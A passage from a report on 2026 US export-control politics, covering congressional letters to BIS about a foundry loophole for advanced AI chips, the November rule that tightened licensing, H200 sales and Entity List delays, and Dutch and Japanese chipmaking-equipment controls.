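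Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pressed this point three days later. In a letter to Kessler (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she wrote that he had failed to confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. BIS had issued guidance on 31 May about sales of AI chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but neither that guidance nor an FAQ on 17 June covered foundries.

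Warren noticed that BIS had first uploaded the June document under a file name beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently for "Foundry Due Diligence", and later changed the name. She asked for all the drafts, as well as licence records and BIS's correspondence with chipmakers. The file name suggests officials had considered guidance on foundries and dropped it.

Moolenaar also wrote to Kessler, in a letter that the select committee released on 10 August. He approved of ending the AI Diffusion Rule but thought that doing so had left it unclear whether foundries still needed licences. Many companies had already assumed that they did, while Warren considered the loophole open. Both wanted BIS to settle the matter. Moolenaar suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming the requirement or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate licence requirement for foundries and packaging companies.

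Young Kim signed neither letter, and she was not the first to raise the issue in Congress that summer. On 8 June, two senators, including Andy Kim, had urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

#### The November rule

BIS acted in November, in the same rule that restricted remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. A foundry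 should now need a licence to ship a presumed AI chip to an unvetted designer in Malaysia or Singapore, the two countries Warren gave as examples. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that BIS has also formally repealed the older AI Diffusion Rule.

이형두 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, that BIS had sharply cut back a fast track that let chipmakers use approved packaging companies to process orders from third countries quickly. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies, but the change also stood to hurt Samsung's foundry business and packaging firms in South Korea, a US ally.

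The senators' appeal and the letters from Warren and Moolenaar added to the pressure for the rule, and Kim's question may have too. In its announcement, BIS (2026) mentions only remote access and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

### Nvidia, DeepSeek and the Entity List

Other members challenged the administration's decisions at the July hearing. By then BIS had approved about $10 billion in licences for the H200, according to Legis1. Huizenga asked about the May guidance, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Nvidia Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised BIS for adding no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding back listings of DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with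 Beijing.

Neither the release from Kim's office nor Wang and LaMattina's report mentions her raising the H200 sales or DeepSeek. Holding back listings to protect relations with Beijing is close to what she objected to in 2023 and 2024, under a Democratic president. The foundry problem was easier for a Republican to raise, since she could press for enforcement without criticising a sale that President Trump had approved.

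### Equipment controls in Japan and the Netherlands

At the July hearing, Kim also asked Kessler how far Japan and the Netherlands had aligned their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. No record of Kessler's answer was found. A year earlier, he had told another congressional hearing that allies must not undermine American controls by "backfilling", or selling China what American companies may not. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that he threatened unilateral action if they did not cooperate.

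The Netherlands and Japan already had substantial controls by the time Kim asked. The Dutch government bans ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China and requires licences for some of its more advanced immersion machines, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 categories of equipment to any country. The Dutch rules are still narrower than the restrictions on all argon fluoride immersion lithography that Kim and the China Task Force sought in 2021.
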